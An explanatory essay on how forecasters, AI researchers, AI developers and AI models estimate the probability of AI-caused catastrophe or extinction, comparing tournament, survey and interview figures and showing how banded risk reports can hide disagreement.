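# Expert disagreement about AI catastrophe and what banded risk estimates hide

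## What the estimates are and how they become bands

Forecasters, AI researchers and employees of AI companies have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. These estimates rest on judgment, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and people's judgments differ. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The ratio between those figures is about eight, and between groups picked for their opposing views it exceeds a hundred. Risk reports often replace such figures with a band, such as "between 1% and 10%". A band suits rough knowledge,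 but it can also hide disagreement among the people whose estimates it replaces.

### The probability of something that can happen only once

Anyone can check a weather forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain by counting how many of the days with that forecast were wet. Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction this way. Some theorists of probability have concluded that figures for single events are meaningless. On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the proportion of trials in which something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the awkward result that a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted a consequence of this kind and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for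 one person.

AI risk estimates treat a probability as a degree of belief. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring this with a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A person's probability for the event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so someone who would trade at 3p has a probability of 3%. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. The coin is already heads or tails, so the 50% describes the person's ignorance. Two people with different evidence, or different readings of the same evidence, can therefore give different numbers without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

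During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, but he could not have collected the money. The usual way around this problem is to ask what price a person thinks is fair for a ticket that pays if the world ends, whether or not she ever bets. The size of the prize also matters. If the ticket pays £1 and the smallest coin is a penny, no price can express a probability between 0 and 1%, so a belief of 0.38% looks the same as a belief of 0.01%. Much of the disagreement about AI lies in that range, and a questionnaire that accepts only whole percentages has the same defect.

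Logic limits these beliefs a little. A person who thinks a catastrophe by 2050 is more likely than one by 2100 has contradicted herself, and someone could offer her bets that she would accept and be certain to lose money on. But the rules of probability permit both 0.01% and 50%. Choosing between them requires a further test such as calibration, which checks whether the things a person rates at 10% happen about one time in ten, and for extinction the result would come too late. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert predictions testable by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls the waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also note that feedback on accuracy arrives slowly in this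 field and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

Past cases do not settle the matter either, because people disagree about which cases are relevant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one groups him with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. A forecaster who groups AI with earlier technologies starts from a very low rate of catastrophe, while one who groups it with the arrival of a more capable competing species starts from a much higher rate.

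### The event, the deadline and the conditions

Public discussion often leaves out the event and the date and speaks only of "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", as Harford reports, but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Without an event and a date, nobody can tell whether Hinton's 10% means the same as another person's 10%.

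Catastrophe is one of three events that recur in the literature. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of May and June 2026, defines it as an event that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of about 8 billion, that means some 800 million deaths. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a 2022 forecasting tournament, draws a comparison with Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death, each of which killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

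In that tournament, extinction meant a fall of the human population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe is broader. The review *Extinction of the human species* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and counts as existential any risk of premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for a desirable future. Some lasting dystopias would qualify even if billions of people survived in them. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction, partly because humanity will die out at some point in any case. Studies differ in the details of their definitions, so an estimate of existential catastrophe should appear with its definition.

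Estimates vary widely depending on which event experts are asked about. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

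Deadlines and conditions matter as much. Experts in the 2026 survey estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates were as follows.

| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
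|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figure in the bottom right of the table is 125 times the one in the top left, although the event and the panel are the same. Anyone who wants one overall figure has to weight the two worlds by how likely they think each is. Suppose for simplicity that no other worlds are possible. Someone who accepts both figures for 2100 and thinks rapid progress is 10% likely arrives at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Someone who accepts the same figures but thinks rapid progress is 90% likely arrives at 9.2%. Their overall figures differ more than threefold, even though they agree on how dangerous AI would be in each world.

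A sceptic's estimate can look pessimistic when it covers a very long period. People whom 80,000 Hours describes as sceptics of AI risk gave a 30% chance of catastrophic AI outcomes over 1,000 years. Estimates also depend on which catastrophes count as caused by AI. In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, and respondents disagreed about how to divide the total. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and substantial.

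### Who makes the estimates

Most published figures come from superforecasters, domain experts or developers, and each has a different claim to a hearing.

The Good Judgment Project, which ran geopolitical forecasting contests, called the top 2% of its participants superforecasters, as *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* recounts. Superforecasters have done very well on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier research that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another, so it is uncertain whether the skill carries over to AI.

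Domain experts, such as AI researchers and AI policy specialists, understand how the systems work and which kinds of failure are technically plausible, but this knowledge doesn't guarantee good predictions. *AIA Forecaster* says that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The survey still argues for listening to experts, because progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular over long periods, and people who know the trends in AI might be able to use a similar regularity to make predictions.

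The tournament gives some reason to take both superforecasters and domain experts seriously, and little reason to prefer either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with known outcomes. Both underestimated the progress of AI, superforecasters more than experts.

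Developers are the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, and those companies' leaders and staff. They see new models and internal test results before outsiders do. They also have a commercial interest that could push their estimates either way, because a low estimate reassures regulators and a high one draws attention to the power of the product. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he put this at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger's statement has an event and a deadline, which Hinton's lacks, but its number is only a lower limit and would fit a belief of 11% or of 90%. Hubinger is also a domain expert by any reasonable test, so the three kinds overlap, and whoever assembles a panel must decide where to place people like him.

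### Odds and factors of ten

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% is one order of magnitude above 0.1% and two above 0.01%. For rare events, the ratio between two probabilities usually matters more than the difference. Going from 0.38% to 3% adds about 2.6 percentage points, as does going from 50% to 52.6%, but the first multiplies the risk by about eight and the second barely changes it. If a catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, a probability of 0.1% means at least 800,000 expected deaths, and a probability of 1% means at least 8 million.

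A logarithmic scale places each probability at its power of ten, so 10% is at −1, 1% at −2 and 0.1% at −3. Equal distances on the scale represent equal ratios. An estimate of 3% is at about −1.5 and one of 0.38% at about −2.4, so they are about nine-tenths of an order of magnitude apart.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a probability p the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, 10% gives 1 to 9 and 1% gives 1 to 99. Below a few per cent, odds and probabilities are nearly equal. Near certainty they differ widely. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but multiplies the odds by eleven, from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

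### The four bands

A scale of bands cuts the logarithmic line at the powers of ten. Four bands cover nearly all the estimates in dispute:

| Band | In plain terms | Position on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | −4 to −3 |
| 0.1–1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | −3 to −2 |
| 1–10% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | −2 to −1 |
| 10–100% | 1 in 10 to certainty | −1 to 0 |

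A value on a boundary, such as exactly 1%, goes into the higher band. By that rule, the median expert's six answers in the 2026 survey fall into three different bands. The top band is much wider than it looks, because it covers everything from a 10% chance of disaster to certainty. The boundaries also put 0.9% and 1.1% in different bands, but 1.1% and 9.9% in the same one.

The first reason for using bands is a lack of data. Engineers can estimate the probability of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want to apply that method to AI, but they note that modern AI systems are not made of parts with known failure rates. Where historical data are scarce or absent, they recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities. A figure like 0.38% implies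 a precision that nobody has. A person's own belief may be equally imprecise. Someone might buy de Finetti's ticket at any price up to 1p, refuse to sell it for less than 5p, and have no single fair price in between. A band of 1–5% describes her belief better than any one number.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticize the safety policies of AI companies for squeezing complicated risks into a few broad categories, which makes it hard to tell different levels of concern apart. The researchers' own bands at least have numerical edges, so an outsider can dispute where a risk is placed. But numerical bands still have an important ambiguity, because "1–10%" can represent either one person's uncertainty or disagreement among several people who are each fairly sure.

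### Three ways to report a panel

A report can turn a panel's estimates of the same event, with the same deadline and conditions, into bands in several ways. A consensus band is a single band for the whole panel, based on the average or median estimate or on a figure the members agree on. A widest band runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. Group bands give each kind of estimator, such as superforecasters, domain experts or developers, a separate band.

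The choice between group bands and a consensus band can greatly change the reported risk. In the tournament, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI was 0.38%, which falls in the 0.1–1% band, and the domain experts' figure was 3%, which falls in the 1–10% band. Group bands would show both. A consensus band based on their simple average of 1.7% would show only 1–10%, which excludes the superforecasters' figure.

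Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in 2022, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. A minister who must decide whether to restrict a new AI model therefore receives a report on a panel that still disagrees. The form of the band determines whether she learns of the disagreement, and it may affect her decision.

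## How far apart forecasters and experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, a two-month debate between opposed camps in 2023 and a survey of a standing panel in 2026. Across these studies, the gap between the two sides' median estimates ranges from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold. Most of that variation comes from whom the Institute invited and which event it asked them about.

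### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap these numbers, but that must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction by AI. The experts included published AI researchers from leading university and company laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. The expert medians for AI come from the AI specialists, 29 of whom answered the extinction question.

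Participants faced 59 questions over four stages, in which they made forecasts, joined teams, read one another's written reasons and revised their answers. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. They paid bonuses to people who did this well and wrote persuasive reasons, as *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. It is unclear how much weight this deserves, since someone can be good at guessing colleagues' opinions without understanding AI.

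Karger, the Institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers split existential catastrophe into separate questions about extinction and catastrophe. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median expert gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. This sixfold gap is slightly smaller than the eightfold gap for extinction.

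The ratio was much larger for the near future. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because superforecasters in 2022 thought human-level AI was unlikely to arrive even by 2050. When the organisers asked them to suppose it would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100.

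The groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimates were 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, while the experts' were 20% and 6%. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. So some of the disagreement about AI is probably about how fragile civilization is, which knowledge of AI may do little to settle.

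The spread within each group was far larger than the gap between the two medians. In the tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero, and some participants answered exactly zero. More than a tenth of the superforecasters put the chance below 0.00002%, or one in five million.

The AI experts were closer together but still disagreed widely. All but two gave estimates spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across the three orders of magnitude between 0.1% and near certainty. The midpoint of that range is about 3%, the same as the group's median. If the spread were exactly even, the chance that two of them picked at random differed by more than *d* orders of magnitude would be (1 − *d*/3)². They would differ by more than a factor of ten 44% of the time and by more than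 a factor of a hundred 11% of the time. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% lies inside the experts' range, so some AI experts were nearer to the typical superforecaster than to the typical AI expert.

A confidence interval around the median can make this spread look small. A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that, for extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. Another reader replied that the interval describes the median and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. The interval also narrows as more people answer, even if their answers stay as far apart.

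The two groups agreed more about where to put resources than about the size of the risks. When the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They did the same with the time of 100 new researchers. The one exception came at the end of the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on prevention. They gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

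### The two camps of 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so strongly about AI. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 22 participants were split evenly between sceptics and people concerned about AI. The sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%, so a gap of about tenfold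 was part of the design.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays that make the case for worrying about AI. The two camps argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarize the other's position. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement and have answers by 2030.

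The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so this definition is only slightly broader than extinction.

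| Camp | Median | Mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned camp's median risk estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start of the debate and still about 170 times at the end. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the policy response to AI.

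The size of the gap depends on which average one uses. The ratio of the means was only about 52, both before and after the debate. The highest final estimate among the sceptics, 2%, accounts for 0.18 of the 0.46 percentage points in the camp's mean but barely affects the median.

The sceptics also disagreed widely among themselves. Their highest final estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, whereas the concerned camp's highest was about 23 times its lowest. The most worried sceptic's estimate, 2%, was close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned camp.

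Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups are closer on this question in ratio, which falls from 170 to 32, but further apart in percentage points, where the gap grows from about 20 to 31. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy.

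The camps' estimates nearly converged over a thousand-year period. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being in that time was 40% in the concerned camp and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the concerned camp put most of it before 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

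### The panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which covers many questions about AI, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's ninth wave ran in May and June 2026.

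*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the experts' overall median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Changing the assumption about AI progress over the next four years thus moved one panel's median fivefold, nearly as much as the sixfold gap between experts and superforecasters in the tournament on catastrophe by 2100.

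The same assumption raised the share of this century's catastrophic risk that the median expert attributed to AI from roughly 30% to about two-thirds.

The 2026 median of 5% is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 for a catastrophe by the same date. The drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the Institute recruited a new panel, and a change of panel can move a median this much even if no one changes their mind.

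The Forecasting Research Institute's highlights of the wave give catastrophe medians only for experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters' estimates are still several times lower. For a much smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%, while the public gave 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

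Superforecasters expect AI to cause some harm. But an event that kills 10% of humanity involves about 16 million times as many deaths as one that kills 50 people, so agreement about the smaller event is weak evidence of agreement about the larger one. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach that scale. Some expected earlier accidents to push governments into protective measures.

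### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It selects four models from those with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models forecast every week, and the headline figure is the median of their four answers.

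On 10 September the median forecast of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These are about 1.6, 3 and 2.5 times the panel experts' medians. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models raised their 2030 estimates by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed that AI abilities would improve faster than they expected over the following six months.

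The figures can change quickly. Harford reported that the forecast for 2050 was below 5% by early October. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so a change in one model's forecast can shift it. The list of models will also change as companies release new ones.

The Institute takes the forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence about questions that have been resolved, but much weaker evidence about the year 2100. The models also read the web before they answer and can find the human forecasts there, so AIRO is not a wholly independent opinion. AIRO does have an advantage over surveys that ask only about the end of the world, because it also covers smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. Harford points out that people can see those losses happen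 and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

### Where a hundredfold gap appears

The table below sets out the gaps in order of size. Each ratio divides the higher median by the lower one.

| Event caused by AI | Groups, with the higher estimate first | Medians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Superforecasters and experts, 2026 | 70% and 62% | 1.1 |
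| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | Concerned and sceptical camps, 2023 | 40% and 30% | 1.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | AI models and panel experts, 2026 | 6% and 2% | 3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 12% and 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 3% and 0.38% | 8 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | Concerned and sceptical camps, 2023 | 32% and 1% | 32 |
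| Catastrophe by 2030 | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 0.35% and 0.01% | 35 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned and sceptical camps, 2023 | 20% and 0.12% | 170 |
| Extinction by 2030 | Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 0.02% and 0.0001% | 200 |

For risks over the whole century, the medians of experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of six to eight. The 170-fold gap is between two camps that the organisers recruited from opposite ends of the range because they disagreed. The concerned camp's 20% is 6.7 times the 3% that AI experts gave for extinction in the tournament, and the sceptics' 0.12% is 3.2 times lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Together, these differences widen the original eightfold gap by a factor of about 21, to about 170. Selection probably explains most of that increase, but not all of it, since the 2023 question covered a slightly broader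 event and came after the release of GPT-4.

The medians of unselected groups differ by more than a hundredfold in only one row, extinction by 2030. The gap is just 0.02 percentage points, but in expected deaths it is the difference between 1.6 million and 8,000. This ratio is less trustworthy than the others because it depends on whether the typical superforecaster meant one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, and forecasters get almost no practice at telling such probabilities apart.

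Individuals' estimates often differ a hundredfold. At the end of the 2023 project, the highest estimate in the concerned camp was 550,000 times the lowest among the sceptics. A newspaper that compares one worried researcher with one sceptic can therefore report very different ratios depending on whom it picks. On the four-band scale, the two camps' 2023 medians fall two bands apart, in 0.1–1% and 10–100%, whereas the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 fall in neighbouring bands.

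## What AI researchers and developers say

The Forecasting Research Institute asked only 29 AI specialists about extinction in its 2022 tournament. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has collected far more estimates by surveying researchers who publish at AI conferences. People who work at AI companies have also given figures in interviews and on social media. Many of these figures are higher than the forecasters', but they often refer to a broader event and have no deadline.

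### The surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace, the lead researcher, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, such as the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

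The main question about disaster asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. A future in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control of their affairs would count. The question has no deadline.

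The 2023 round, which AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. In 2024 the median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in the middle answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

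According to the commentator Richard Hanania, the median answer in 2024 was 10%, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, a quarter gave 25% or more, and some gave as much as 100%. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined the answers of 1,489 people to three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%. On the four-band scale, about half the researchers are in the top band, roughly a quarter are in the 1–10% band, and most of the rest are lower.

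The median of 10% is exactly on the boundary between the top two bands. If two dozen of the 1,489 respondents had written 9% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen in the lower band. The combined mean of 18.2% is well inside the top band, but most of it comes from respondents who answered 10% or more. The 49% who answered below 10% can't have contributed more than 4.9 of the 18.2 points.

With a response rate of 10%, the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 round was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts checked that round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This check can rule out some distortions, such as a shortage of replies from one country, but it can't show whether the more worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

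The sample probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the organisers think so because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts got its addresses. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they predate all AI models from 2025 and 2026.

Researchers who give AI catastrophe a high probability don't necessarily worry about it most. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Among the AI Impacts respondents, 34% wanted faster progress over the next five years, 34% wanted slower progress, and 29% preferred the current pace.

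Another team put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Like AIRO's forecasts, these answers are not independent of human opinion, because the models' training text probably includes reports of these surveys.

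### Numbers from people who build AI

The survey probably under-represents the leading companies, so evidence of their staff's views comes mainly from public statements. Several of these followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported him in a post on X, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman that is sceptical of such predictions, gives two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives a figure from Neel Nanda. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation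 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives an older, much-quoted range from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| Speaker | Date | Probability | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70%, as reported | Human extinction | Three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated |
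| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None stated |

All five are in the top band, but they are not a fair sample of developers. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade says the same. It had released 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. One of the interviewees, Mary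 Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

Low estimates from developers are harder to find. Lists of risk estimates usually put Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, below 0.01%, citing his remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Asteroids large enough to do that strike roughly once in a hundred million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. Taken literally, LeCun's comparison implies a probability at least a hundred times lower than 0.01%. At the other extreme, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

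Many sceptics give no number. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, as saying that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". A list of numerical estimates leaves him out. People who think a risk is negligible have little reason to work out whether it is 0.01% or 0.0001%, so such lists probably make developers as a group look more worried than they are.

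Some worried people also avoid numbers. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. By November he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). "Reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%. Mother Jones notes that even the people who fear AI most usually think such extreme risks are a few years away.

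Christiano made the November statement in a personal capacity, and the figures in the table are also personal estimates. Hubinger wrote that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, but the 10% was his own estimate. No major developer appears to have published a probability of catastrophe as a company, and the companies' risk reports mostly rate the danger in words. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it gave no probability. A company that published a figure of 10% would have to explain to regulators and courts why it was still building the technology, which may be one reason none has.

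### What a number in an interview lacks

Speakers in interviews choose the event and deadline for their own predictions and often leave one out, whereas a forecasting study's organisers set both. Amodei's phrase could describe anything from extinction to a decade of economic collapse, so two readers could agree on what had happened and still disagree about whether his prediction had come true.

When an estimate has no deadline, the risk it implies for a given period can vary several-fold. Suppose Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% for the next ten years. If the risk stayed the same in every later decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%. If almost all the danger came from the first few years of very capable AI, the chance by 2100 would stay near 10%. Irving's 50% could mean a risk over the next decade that is much greater than Hubinger's, equal to it or smaller, depending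 on when Irving expects the disaster.

Conditions have a similar effect. Williams's 70% applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. If he thought there was a 50% chance that at least one of these would happen, and that either would remove the danger, his overall figure would be 35%.

Deadlines also get lost or changed when other people repeat a figure. The Los Angeles Times article correctly gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade", but the summary above the article says "this decade". That shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the same 10% estimate much more alarming.

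An estimate taken from a list can also be presented as an estimate of a different event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes figures of 50% for both Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton from Wikipedia's list and describes them as estimates of human extinction. In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time, which includes outcomes that most people survive. The listed 50% is close to the second figure but more than double the first, which is for an outcome closer to extinction.

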